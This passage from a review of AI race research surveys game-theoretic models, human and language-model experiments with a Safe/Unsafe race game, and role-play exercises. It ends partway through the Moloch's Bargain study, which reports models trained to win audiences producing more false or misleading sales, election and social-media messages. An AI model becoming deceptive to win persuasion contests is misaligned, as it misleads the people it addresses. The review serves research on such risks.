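Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show that making firms liable for all the harm they cause isn't always best. If customers gain twice as much from a safe product as the firm earns, the firm receives a third of the total benefit and should be liable for a third of the harm. With greater liability, it would wait too long to release a useful product. Even with liability at the right level, competing firms may release too early because the first to release gets a larger market share.

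Gan estimates how much each of these two pressures contributes, using a scenario in which three companies would face a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. The companies devote half of their compute to making AI more capable. If each counted the danger to all three as its own, this share would fall to about 3 percent. If there were no prize for being first, it would fall to about 0.3 percent. A common rule chosen to maximise the companies' joint payoff would set the share at 0.06 percent and reduce the chance of catastrophe to about 6 percent. If only one company adopted that limit, the others would slow a little, and the risk would fall by 27 percent as much as under the common rule.

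These figures depend on the scenario. Gan assumes that racing companies spend half their compute on research and sets the strength of the contest to produce that share. Any research spending that the other forces can't explain is therefore attributed to the contest. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, the ranking reverses, and making companies count the full danger slows them more than removing the prize does. Both changes still slow them considerably.

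### Why one round cannot show compounding

Armstrong and colleagues mention a "ratchet effect" in which each team reduces its precautions slightly in response to the others. In the example with a lead of 0.2 and enmity 0.5, the leader might begin with complete safety. The runner-up then lowers its safety to just below 0.8 to overtake it, the leader trims its own precautions to get back in front, and this repeats until the leader reaches 0.4 and the runner-up 0.2. The lead and the enmity fix this end point in advance, and nothing pushes safety lower after that, even though the process looks like accumulation.

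If the same teams ran the same race every year, the leader would choose a safety level of 0.4 every time. The cumulative risk would grow, but safety would keep falling only if one race made the next one worse, and nothing in the model carries over between races.

Linking one race to the next could push safety in either direction. Suppose winning one race increases the leader's advantage in the next from 0.2 to 0.4. At enmity 0.5, the leader can then maintain safety of 0.8, so competition makes it more careful over time. If the runner-up instead copies the winner's methods and halves the gap to 0.1, the leader can maintain safety of only 0.2. The model gives no reason to expect one outcome over the other, so it can't support the claim that losses compound.

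A second round also gives competitors new options. In a model by Choi and colleagues, firms can withdraw a product that turns out to be unsafe, and can learn from a rival's experience before releasing their own. When the products are likely to share the same flaws and testing is not very informative, each firm may wait for the other to take the risk. Too few firms then release early, even judged by the firms' joint interest.

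Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that races may become more decisive as they go on. Early in the work on the atomic bomb, when nobody knew how much uranium it would need, American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. As the estimates improved, the Americans concealed their findings and pushed ahead faster. A model with a single choice of safety level can't represent such a change. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms choose their speed at every moment, so they can respond to how far the race has gone.

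## Models of a race that unfolds over time

A competitor that can change its speed during a race can slow down when its rival does, or threaten to speed up if the rival breaks a promise. Fudenberg and Koh ask when such responses are enough to keep two profit-seeking firms at a safe pace without a government or an enforceable agreement.

### Two firms and a rising safety level

In this model, a firm's speed can be anything from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past progress. Safety work, which can stand for alignment research or for the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed that is slower than racing. There is no danger as long as the more capable firm stays at or below the level safety work has reached. Above that level, a disaster can occur at some hazard rate, and it would permanently end both firms' profits.

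Progress raises a firm's profit and lowers its rival's. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a year of racing adds 10 percentage points to a firm's profit growth and takes 6 points from its rival's, and that safety work advances half as fast as racing firms do. If both firms race, each one's profit grows by 4 percent a year. If both pace, advancing only as fast as safety work, each one's profit grows by 2 percent a year without any danger.

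In the simplest version, the hazard rate is the same no matter how far the leading firm is above the safety level. A constant hazard reduces the expected value of future profits just as slower growth would. Racing under a 1 percent annual hazard is therefore worth as much as safe growth of 3 percent, and racing under a 2 percent hazard is worth the same as pacing. Above 2 percent, both firms are better off if both pace.

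Both firms may race anyway. If they slow to half speed together for a year, each loses 5 points of growth from its own progress but regains 3 because its rival is slower too, for a net loss of 2. A firm that slows down alone loses the full 5. It avoids at most a year of danger, and only if it is ahead, because a rival that is level and still racing creates the same danger by itself. Slowing down against a rival that always races therefore isn't worthwhile until the hazard exceeds 5 percent a year.

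This gives three regions. In the formulas, g is the speed of safety work, α is what a firm gains from its own progress, and β is what it loses from its rival's progress.

| Hazard rate in the example | General condition | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2% a year | Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing |
| 2% to 5% a year | Between the two cutoffs | Racing or pacing |
| Above 5% a year | Above (1 − g)α | Only pacing |

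At a hazard of 4 percent, with future profits discounted at 6 percent a year, pacing is worth 25 times a firm's current annual profit and racing about 17 times. Both firms want to pace, but neither gains by being the first to do so. This problem is easier than the one in the table of two companies choosing whether to cut testing, where each did better by cutting it regardless of what the other did. Here, neither firm would have a reason to race if each were convinced that the other would pace.

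Disaster can be likely even in the region where the hazard is low and only racing is possible. At a hazard of 1.9 percent a year, both firms prefer to race, although the chance of a disaster within fifty years is about 61 percent. The firms count only their own lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the harm to everyone else.

Faster safety work lowers both cutoffs, because firms then give up less growth by slowing to match its pace. If safety work advanced at 80 percent of racing speed, the cutoffs in the example would fall to 0.8 and 2 percent. But firms in the model can't speed up safety work, however much they spend.

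### When it is too late to stop

Suppose the two firms have been racing and now consider pausing until safety work catches up. During the pause, their profits stay flat and the danger from their existing systems continues. In the example with a 4 percent hazard, the pause is worthwhile only if it lasts no more than about eight years. Each year of racing adds a year to the necessary pause, so after about eight years of racing the pause would be too long to be worthwhile. From then on both firms prefer to keep racing, even though at the start both would have preferred to pace.

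Such a limit exists whenever the firms initially prefer pacing, including when the hazard grows with the distance above the safety level. It is a form of compounding, because past racing weakens the case for stopping, and the single-choice models have no equivalent. How soon the limit arrives depends entirely on the parameter values, which nobody has measured for real companies.

### Three companies and an 18-month takeoff

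Gan studies a shorter and more dangerous period, the "takeoff," which begins when AI can do the engineering work of machine learning and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. In Gan's scenario, the three companies get through the takeoff in 18 months at full speed. Gan takes that length and the scenario's 75 percent chance of catastrophe from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats both figures as parts of a scenario, not estimates.

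Safety knowledge accumulates in this model. Each company spends 5 percent of its compute on safety, and each month of that work reduces the hazard at every later stage by about 8 percent. A company that slows down therefore knows more about how to control each dangerous level of capability when it reaches it. But it also spends longer at each level, and an AI system already in use keeps creating danger, so slowing down helps only if the extra knowledge reduces the risk by more than the extra time adds to it.

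Gan measures companies' reluctance to wait by how much total hazard (the sum of the monthly rates) another month of delay must remove before they accept it. Under a common rule that serves the companies' joint interest, a reduction of 0.25 percentage points is enough, which covers the cost of receiving profits a month later. A racing company requires 8.3 points. Of the difference, 0.5 points arise because each company counts only a third of the danger it creates, and the other 7.5 come from the contest to win the prize.

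The common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe to about 6 percent by stretching the takeoff from 18 months to 69. It limits capability research to 0.06 percent of compute, which is close to a ban. Milder limits achieve much less because Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so a company that halves its research share finishes only about four months later. If the rule could delay the finish by no more than a year, the chance of catastrophe would still be 47 percent. If only one company adopted the strict limit, its rivals would still spend 35 percent of their compute on research, down from 50, and the chance of catastrophe would be 57 percent.

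The share of the danger that comes from the contest depends on which cause Gan removes first, because the two reinforce each other. A company that ignores two-thirds of the danger it creates will take more risk for the same prize. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule. In a second scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 25 percent at full speed. A common rule reduces that chance to about 4 percent, and the contest accounts for 44 percent of the difference. A common rule removes most of the danger in both scenarios, but the second gives less support to the view that the prize is the main cause.

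### Audits without a speed limit

Gan also applies the model to the White House accord of September 2026, in which six companies promised safety controls and audits but accepted no limit on speed. Gan concludes that the accord would not slow the race. This conclusion follows almost directly from the model's assumptions, because companies in the model speed up to win a prize, and the accord does not change the prize.

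In the model, better safety work reduces the risk much less if companies keep racing than if they also follow a common rule on speed. If every company raised the share of its compute used for safety from 5 to 25 percent, racing companies would put all the rest into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 percent. If they also followed a common rule on speed, it would fall to about 4 percent. If audits instead made safety research 25 percent more productive, the risk would fall to 63 percent at an unchanged speed, but the companies would respond by speeding up, raising it to 66 percent.

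A fall of 21 percentage points is still a large benefit, so these results don't make audits pointless. Companies would also probably speed up less than the model predicts. In the model, they earn nothing from serving customers during the takeoff, so they lose no revenue when they divert all the compute used for customers to research. Real companies need that revenue to pay their bills. Gan doesn't model how well the audits would work.

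### Where the calibration fails

Gan's calibration requires racing companies to spend half of their compute on capability research, but in some scenarios no strength of contest makes them do so. If the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months at full speed, the same total danger is packed into fewer months, so lingering at each stage is more dangerous and delay saves less. A company whose rivals spent half of their compute on research would then do better either by almost stopping or by going as fast as it could. When Gan keeps the contest at its original strength, companies facing a 12-month takeoff spend 95 percent of their compute on research, the most they can. They still race, but the model no longer explains why they would spend half of their compute on research.

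The calibration also fails if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, because companies would then spend more than half of their compute on research even without a prize. In surveys that Gan cites, AI researchers' median estimates of the chance of catastrophe are 5 to 10 percent. Those estimates don't assume a full-speed takeoff, so the model's figure should be higher, though perhaps not by much.

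A more basic uncertainty is how much safety research reduces the hazard. Gan acknowledges in a companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), that nobody has measured this. If companies learned nothing from the research, delay would only prolong their exposure, and even a common rule would not slow them down. The figure of 8 percent a month combines the AI Futures Project's judgement that strict regulation could reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent with Gan's assumption that a 12-month pause would have the same effect.

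### A catastrophe that drops out of the decision

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the prospect of a catastrophe, however large, would not persuade everyone to wait if it would strike both sides equally.

Suppose two states can each deploy an advanced AI that has a 50 percent chance of working safely, and deploying it reduces a state's payoff by 10. If the AI works safely, the state that deployed it gains 60 and the other gets nothing. If it doesn't, the result is a catastrophe in which each state loses 100. Deploying first has an expected value of −30 (half of 60, minus half of 100, minus 10), while letting the rival deploy has an expected value of −50. Each state would therefore rather deploy first, even though it expects to lose by doing so. If each state lost 1,000 in a catastrophe instead, the expected values would be −480 and −500. Deploying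 first would still be better by 20, because a state's expected loss from catastrophe is the same whichever state deploys.

Tan calls the range of prizes for which states deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". In the example it runs from 20 to 120. With the larger catastrophe it runs from 20 to 1,020, so a worse catastrophe widens the region.

The cancellation depends on the assumption that the rival will certainly deploy if the first state waits. If the rival might also hold back, and both states then get zero, deploying is better only when the rival is more than 60 percent likely to deploy with the smaller catastrophe, or more than 96 percent likely with the larger one. The size of the catastrophe therefore matters a great deal once there is real doubt about whether the rival will deploy. Tan cites a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which restraint becomes stable once the expected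 harm exceeds the advantage of moving first, but responds that the model describes the situation before a race begins. In a race already under way, Tan treats the rival's acceleration as given. That may describe how some leaders think, but it rules out by assumption the possibility that Fudenberg and Koh set out to study.

Tan's result about overconfidence is harder to dismiss. If a state believes its own system has a 50 percent chance of being safe but its rival's has only 40 percent, a worse catastrophe gives it more reason to deploy first. Its advantage from deploying rises from 20 to 30 when the loss from catastrophe is 100, and to 120 when the loss is 1,000. Both states can believe this about each other, and those most worried about catastrophe then have the strongest reason to hurry.

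As a remedy, Tan suggests that developers put up a large deposit, which they lose if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a disaster follows. This would avoid relying on courts to collect damages after a catastrophe. The deposit that fully corrects the incentive is twice the cost of the catastrophe. Nobody could pay that much if the catastrophe were global, but a smaller deposit would still discourage some unsafe deployments.

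### Waiting to learn

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models a race in which rival states have a reason to wait. In each round, a state can deploy the most powerful version of the technology that it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or hold off. It may then learn more before the next round. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy without risk. A disaster is worse for both states than losing the race.

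When enmity is low enough, both states can wait until one has mastered the technology, and no disaster occurs, because a state that can tolerate losing has little to gain from gambling now. In Tan's comparison, by contrast, waiting only lets the rival take the same gamble. A bitter enemy that is behind may still gamble if its crude version has a reasonable chance of working, but catching up might make it more careful, because it could then get the same performance more safely.

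The model also shows how safety research can backfire. In one example with fairly low enmity, if the chance of disaster from each use is above about 20 percent, both states hold back their most powerful version when one is ahead and choose a weaker version when they are level. If research reduces that chance to 16 percent, they use the most powerful version at every stage, and the overall risk of disaster rises. Further improvements reduce the overall risk because the states are already using the most powerful version at every stage. Racing companies in Gan's model also respond to better safety research by taking more risk, but the total risk still falls.

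### Whether rivals should see one another

The 2013 model of Armstrong and colleagues suggests that teams that know their rivals' capabilities are never safer than teams in complete ignorance. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make pacing harder. These results are compatible because teams can use information in different ways in the two settings. In the 2013 model, teams learn where they stand and then make a single choice, to which rivals cannot respond. When a race unfolds over time, a firm can also use information to check whether its rival is keeping to the agreed pace, and respond if it is not.

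Fudenberg and Koh model secrecy by assuming that a firm's new capabilities stay hidden until it deploys them, so it can race in secret and build a lead before its rival responds. In the earlier example, the firms only just prefer pacing at a hazard of 2.1 percent a year, and the model's formula implies that they can sustain it only if the delay before deployment is at most about ten months. At 4 percent, they could sustain it even with a delay of 23 years. Secrecy is therefore most damaging when the firms are nearly indifferent between racing and pacing.

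*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms whose only choice is when to stop for good, and which learn of a rival's stop after a random delay. If the news is too slow, racing until disaster can be an equilibrium, because a firm that stops first may wait too long for its rival to follow. Faster news can also do harm when firms suspect that their rival may never stop, because it tempts each firm to wait for proof that the other will stop before it stops itself.

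In one numerical example, the hazard is extremely high and each unit of time can be read as a year. If each firm thinks there is only about an 8 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop, both can still stop together when news takes more than about 2.3 years on average to arrive. When it takes between seven months and 2.3 years, they race to disaster, because waiting for proof now has little downside but stopping first is still not worthwhile. When it takes less than seven months, stopping first is worthwhile. In this example, a modest improvement in monitoring could therefore make matters worse, while a large one would help.

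Tan expects monitoring to reduce the pressure to race early on, when it can show that a rival is years from success, but to increase it near the end. A state that sees its rival about to win might deploy an unsafe system first. Tan argues this informally and doesn't derive it from the equations. *Safety Not Guaranteed* raises a similar concern about a world without secrets. Openness may make bitter rivals more careful if it brings them level, but it could also bring a distant laggard close enough to gamble on safety.

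Unlike monitoring, publishing research findings lets rivals use what they see. Immediate publication slows the companies in Gan's model partly because none can get ahead, and partly because each finding moves every company forward, so the company that made it bears its share of the total danger that results. Delaying publication would give the discoverer a head start and restore some of the competition.

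Companies trying to hold back together therefore benefit most from quick, reliable evidence that the others are keeping to the limit. A public ranking of who is ahead is less useful, and it could be dangerous if small leads decide the race, as Emery-Xu and colleagues found. Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting an outside evaluator, such as Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), track progress inside each company. In principle, the evaluator could confirm that a company was keeping to the limit without publishing how its systems compared with its rivals'.

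### What accumulates in these models

In Gan's model, both exposure to danger and the safety knowledge that reduces the danger build up during the takeoff. Gan assumes the danger ends when the takeoff does, so a company has to get through that period only once. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the gap between capability and safety grows as firms race and can become too large to be worth closing. In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's model, states accumulate knowledge that eventually makes the technology safe. Tan's paper sets the decision within a race over time, but its comparison takes place at a single moment, so nothing builds up.

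None of these models includes a gradual loss of privacy, honesty or human control. In them, a disaster either happens or doesn't, and until it does, the firms keep their profits and their ability to change course. Competitors therefore have a selfish reason to be careful, which they may not have when the value at stake belongs to someone else. If a firm in Fudenberg and Koh's model could grow faster by giving up its customers' privacy, without any risk to its own profits, it would face zero hazard, which is well inside the region where racing is the only equilibrium.

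## Experiments in which people and AI models play a race

In the formal models, competitors work out which choice has the highest payoff and make it. Real people might instead copy a rival, panic, or stay careful when the payoffs favour recklessness. Experiments can show how people behave, but only under rules that already make cutting corners the way to win.

### A race in which teams copy success

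The main experiment takes its rules from a model in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). Teams advance towards a prize over many rounds. A team that ignores safety moves faster and saves the cost of precautions, but it may suffer a setback that wipes out its earnings. Teams tend to copy whichever behaviour earns more, so unsafe behaviour can spread even if no team calculates the best strategy.

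Suppose unsafe teams move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, and the prize is so large and close that nothing else matters. Two unsafe teams split the prize just as two safe teams would, but reach it 1.5 times as fast. If p is the chance of a setback, they earn more per round than two safe teams when 1.5 × (1 − p) > 1, or when p is below one third.

Whether unsafe behaviour spreads depends instead on whether safe or unsafe teams do better when half of their rivals are safe and half are unsafe. A safe team gets half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe team gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, which is three times as much in total, and it finishes 1.5 times as fast. The unsafe team therefore does better when 4.5 × (1 − p) is greater than 1, which means when p is below 78 percent.

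When the chance of a setback is between 33 and 78 percent, all the teams would be better off developing AI safely, but copying one another leads them to develop it unsafely. Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone. Above 78 percent, safe development spreads without any help. Below 33 percent, they conclude that unsafe development is better for everyone and that regulation would do harm, but this counts only the effects on the teams. If a setback also hurt the public, a 30 percent chance of one could be far too high.

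A regulator who doesn't know which zone an industry is in may punish worthwhile risk-taking. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) reports that later versions of the model avoid this problem by punishing unsafe behaviour only in teams that voluntarily promised to be safe. Unsafe behaviour then becomes much rarer in the dilemma zone, while useful risk-taking continues below it. Like most models in this literature, these versions give the winner nearly everything, an assumption that *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) lists among the field's gaps.

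### Safe or Unsafe for a prize of 100

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, turned a version of this race into a game for pairs of people recruited online. Each player ran a company and, in every round, chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time as their rival. Safe moved the company forward 1 step and Unsafe moved it 1.5. Each choice also earned a small immediate payment.

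| Player's payment for the round | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, for an average of nine rounds. The player who had gone further at the end won 100 units, worth £2. If the two players were level, they split the prize.

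The winner also risked a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The probability of this setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. In the 60 percent group, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30 percent chance of losing everything. The loser got no prize but kept the small payments and faced no risk of a setback.

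If both players always choose Safe, each can expect half the prize plus nine payments of 1, or 59 units. A player who always chooses Unsafe against a rival who always chooses Safe wins the whole prize plus nine payments of 2.4, or 121.6 units, but keeps them only if there is no setback. The table gives the expected earnings for players who never change their choice.

| Player's constant choice | Against a rival who is always Safe | Against a rival who is always Unsafe |
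|---|---|---|
| Safe | 59 | 5.4 |
| Unsafe, maximum risk 10% | 109.4 | 61.2 |
| Unsafe, maximum risk 60% | 48.6 | 27.2 |
| Unsafe, maximum risk 90% | 12.2 | 6.8 |

At 10 percent, Unsafe gives a higher expected payoff whatever the rival does, and two Unsafe players earn slightly more than two Safe ones, so the players lose nothing by racing. At 60 and 90 percent, Safe is the better reply to a Safe rival and Unsafe is the better reply to an Unsafe one. Either mutual safety or mutual risk-taking can therefore persist, as racing and pacing can in the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model. At 90 percent, two Unsafe players expect 6.8 units each, when they could have had 59 if both had chosen Safe, but a player who switches to Safe alone gets only 5.4.

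Mutual safety is more fragile if players can switch between Safe and Unsafe during the race. A player who chooses Unsafe once and then always Safe beats an always-Safe rival by half a step. In a nine-round race, that player's setback risk is only 10 percent even in the 90 percent group, and the player can expect about 99 units instead of 59. Fernández Domingos and Han therefore find that unconditional safety is never an equilibrium once they add strategies that copy the rival's last move. In the 90 percent group, the only equilibrium among their four strategies is to start Safe and then copy the rival.

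That result depends partly on an odd feature of the game, which is that whoever comes second never faces a setback. Someone who starts Safe and then copies an Unsafe rival stays half a step behind and collects about 16.6 units. At 90 percent, this is better than sharing first place. By contrast, most of the disasters people fear from AI would also harm whoever came second.

### What the players did

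Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered two main predictions. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also expected a player's general attitude to risk, measured with a choice among six gambles, to predict Unsafe choices.

Neither prediction came true. In the main regressions, which cover 338 participants and 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards, players chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time at both levels of risk. The failure of the first prediction is informative because the 60 percent risk lies inside the earlier model's dilemma zone and the 90 percent risk lies above it, so a population that copied success would have behaved very differently in the two groups.

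The researchers added the 10 percent group after seeing these results. Its members chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time, significantly more often in a simple comparison. But this group played months later, and 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group. In regressions that account for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the difference is no longer significant. Players in the 10 percent group also chose Safe more than a third of the time, even though they had almost no selfish reason to do so. Some may have misunderstood the game or disliked pressing a button marked "Unsafe".

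The clearest other pattern Fernández Domingos and Han found was that players responded to their rival's last choice. In the main regressions, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high after the rival chose Unsafe as after the rival chose Safe. With a factor of 1.8, a player who chose Unsafe half the time after the rival chose Safe would choose it about 65 percent of the time after the rival chose Unsafe.

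Even this result is uncertain. The researchers had also registered a different type of regression in advance, and it gave odds only about 1.3 times as high, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Still, people in many other repeated games copy what the other player has just done, so it would be surprising if nobody did so here. Copying could spread restraint as well as recklessness, since a Safe choice also made a Safe reply more likely.

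The researchers fitted a model of imitation to the results, using four strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that copy the rival after a Safe or an Unsafe start. When players strongly imitate successful strategies, the model predicts almost entirely Unsafe play at 10 and 60 percent and almost none at 90 percent. It comes close to people's real choices only when imitation is very weak and players switch strategies at random fairly often. The fit therefore gives little support to the idea that success determined which strategies people used.

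### Whether falling behind makes players reckless

The paper's title is stronger than its evidence. In the fullest regression, players who were one step ahead had about a quarter lower odds of choosing Unsafe, but only when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. This result is barely significant by the usual test, and it is not significant if the regression leaves out the player's first-round choice. Among players who had chosen Unsafe in the previous round, those who were ahead were estimated to be more likely to choose it again. A simpler regression that averages over these situations shows no significant effect of position, and its estimate is in the opposite direction to the title's claim.

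The word "drives" is also a problem, because the experimenters didn't assign players to fall behind. A player falls behind in this game only by choosing Safe more often than the rival, so players in second place tend to be more cautious. That could hide a real fear of falling behind or create a false impression of one. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that their regressions don't isolate causes. Giving randomly chosen players a head start and checking whether their rivals took more risks would be a cleaner test.

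The experiment also had no group that played without a rival, so it can't show that competition made anyone less careful. It can't show that recklessness wins either, because under the rules whoever chooses Unsafe more often finishes first. Each person played only one race, and a setback harmed only the winner, so the game leaves out both the externality and any lasting loss of value. It does provide modest evidence that people match a rival's risk-taking, even when the two are strangers playing for a couple of pounds.

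### Language models in the same game

In August 2026, *Humans Are More Diverse*, by Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, reported putting seven commercial language models in the same two-player race, each playing against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, human players chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time, while the models' rates ranged from 17 to 83 percent.

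| Player | Unsafe choices, rounds 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

(The seventh model, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, fell between the other two Gemini models.)

The models followed different policies, which the averages don't show. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 12 to 15 percent of the time at every level of risk. Gemini-3-Flash always chose Unsafe when the maximum risk was 10 percent, but only 54 percent of the time when it was 90 percent. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe in nearly every round at the lowest risk and Safe in nearly every round at the highest. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, but its choices depended very little on what its rival had just done.

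Individual people also varied far more than repeated runs of one model. Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven common patterns of play. Humans appeared in all eleven, while every run of Claude Opus 5 fell into two. If many companies relied on the same model for competitive decisions, they might behave more alike than their human managers would. Whether that made a race safer would depend on the model they chose.

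A model can choose Safe or Unsafe without understanding the race, so the researchers also tested comprehension in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that is not one of the seven. It answered 97 percent of questions about the rules correctly and always found the right payment for a single round. But it worked out the current state of the race only 37 percent of the time, how a move would change that state 22 percent of the time, and expected earnings 17 percent of the time. The larger models may well understand the race better, but their choices alone can't show that they do.

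The wording of the task also affected Qwen's choices. Pham and colleagues presented the same game to Qwen in several different stories. In a story about technology companies it never chose Unsafe, while in others it did so up to a third of the time. They also replaced the words "Safe" and "Unsafe" with the letters P and Q. Changing the story then affected Qwen's choices when P meant Safe but not when Q did, a difference that no strategic reason could explain.

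Instructions had the largest effect of all. Moving from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking description of the company's executive raised Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among the human players, by contrast, measured attitude to risk had almost no connection with how they played. A company that delegates such decisions to an AI model may therefore get roughly as much caution as it asks for, at least from models that nobody has trained to win. (Experiments that train models to win over audiences examine what happens when somebody does.)

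It is also hard to tell from the models' choices whether falling behind causes recklessness. In races with three to five companies and no instructions about risk, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33 percent of the time when it was last and 20 percent when it was leading or tied for the lead. With risk-seeking instructions, the order reversed, and it chose Unsafe 50 percent of the time when last and 63 percent when leading. Unsafe choices move a company forward, and Pham and colleagues suspect that the order reversed because the companies in front were disproportionately those already inclined to make such choices, not because of how a leader thinks.

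### Role-playing the race

The role-playing game *Intelligence Rising* includes diplomacy, espionage, elections and war, which the two-choice game leaves out. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes what three facilitators observed in 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024.

Typically, 8 to 12 people divide into four teams, two playing governments and two playing technology companies. Each turn represents about two years. The teams decide how to use their AI researchers and take up to two other actions they make up themselves, openly or in secret. They might sign a treaty, blockade Taiwan or steal a rival's research. The facilitator then decides what happens. The most advanced technology in the game is an AI that would transform society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

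The players knew more about AI than most people do. They included staff of AI companies, insurers and think tanks, as well as students. Five games took place at effective altruism conferences, where concern about AI risk is common. At least 39 of the 43 games included someone who worked in AI development or governance or was training to do so.

Companies typically devoted most of their research to making AI more capable, and either ignored safety until near the end or tried to persuade governments to pay for it. Governments mostly reacted to the last problem while companies were creating the next. When teams agreed to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly, at least one of them usually broke the agreement secretly. In quite a few games, the losing side attacked the leader to stop it from finishing.

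No team ever delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of an imminent safety concern, even though the facilitator explicitly offered that choice to the team about to deploy in almost every game. Many of the players who turned it down already knew the arguments for caution, and some had spent the game making those arguments to everyone else. This fits the view that a race can override good intentions.

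This is still weak evidence about real companies. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list among the paper's limitations that the facilitators helped design the game, decided the results of players' actions and wrote the paper. The facilitators relied partly on memory, since they had filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. They also exchanged lessons between games, so their three sets of impressions are not independent.

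Some of the recurring patterns came from the rules. The designers wrote the game so that companies would race ahead and create problems unless governments acted early, and they gave each team its own conditions for victory. When companies outpaced governments, the result therefore reflected the designers' assumption. The rules also largely explain the steady fall in "global stability", which looks like compounding. This score typically dropped from 7 out of 10 to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn, because the rules attach harmful side effects to new AI products and players have to use their limited actions to repair them.

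Players had little to lose by deploying a dangerous AI at the end of a game, and doing so let them find out how the story ended. Most games took place in Britain or the United States, so when the Chinese government seemed relatively cautious, this reflected what mainly Western players imagined. The facilitators noticed that confident players were not necessarily accurate, and that even Americans struggled to switch from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other.

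The first published description of the game, *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019), proposed it as a way to explore plausible futures, educate people and find gaps in research. The game is more useful for these purposes than for prediction. For example, the attacks on the leader reveal a gap in most of the formal race models, in which a competitor that is behind can only speed up, slow down or accept defeat. A large lead makes the race safer in the simplest of those models, but it could provoke a war if competitors can also sabotage the leader.

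## Experiments in which AI models are trained or placed in competition

The rules of the race games made Unsafe the faster choice, so the games couldn't test whether giving up value helps anyone win. In other experiments, where the rules don't decide this in advance, researchers reward AI models for winning customers, voters or contracts, and then check whether the models have become less honest.

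### Training a model to win an audience

The best known of these experiments is *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), named after Scott Alexander's essay. El and Zou trained two small open models of about 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches based on Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from the biographies of US congressional candidates, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed them to stay truthful.

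A separate model, GPT-4o-mini, played an audience of 20 characters with different biographies. For each product, candidate or article, the model in training wrote two messages. Each character explained what it thought of both messages and then chose one.

El and Zou compared two ways of learning from these choices. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the message that most characters preferred, along with the reasoning that produced it, and discards the other message. Text feedback adds a second task, predicting what the characters said about both messages, which can teach the model which parts of a message worked.

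To measure success, El and Zou had the audience choose between messages from the trained model and the original model, using 1,024 new products, candidates or articles per task. To measure harm, they used five GPT-4o probes. Some compared each message with its source to flag false or misleading claims, and others checked for populist rhetoric or encouragement of unsafe behaviour. People then checked 20 examples from each probe. They agreed with GPT-4o on 16 examples for unsafe encouragement and on 18 for each of the other four probes.

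The table gives the share of contests that each trained model won against its original version (50 percent would mean no improvement) and the share of its messages that GPT-4o flagged as false or misleading.

| Task and model | Flagged before training | Rejection fine-tuning: won | Flagged | Text feedback: won | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.91% | 50.1% | 1.43% | 50.5% | 1.27% |
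| Sales, Llama | 2.28% | 56.3% | 2.41% | 55.9% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 5.70% | 52.4% | 6.97% | 53.0% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 5.08% | 54.2% | 6.41% | 54.9% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 1.66% | 55.4% | 3.97% | 57.5% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 7.78% | 52.8% | 6.64% | 52.4% | 5.53% |

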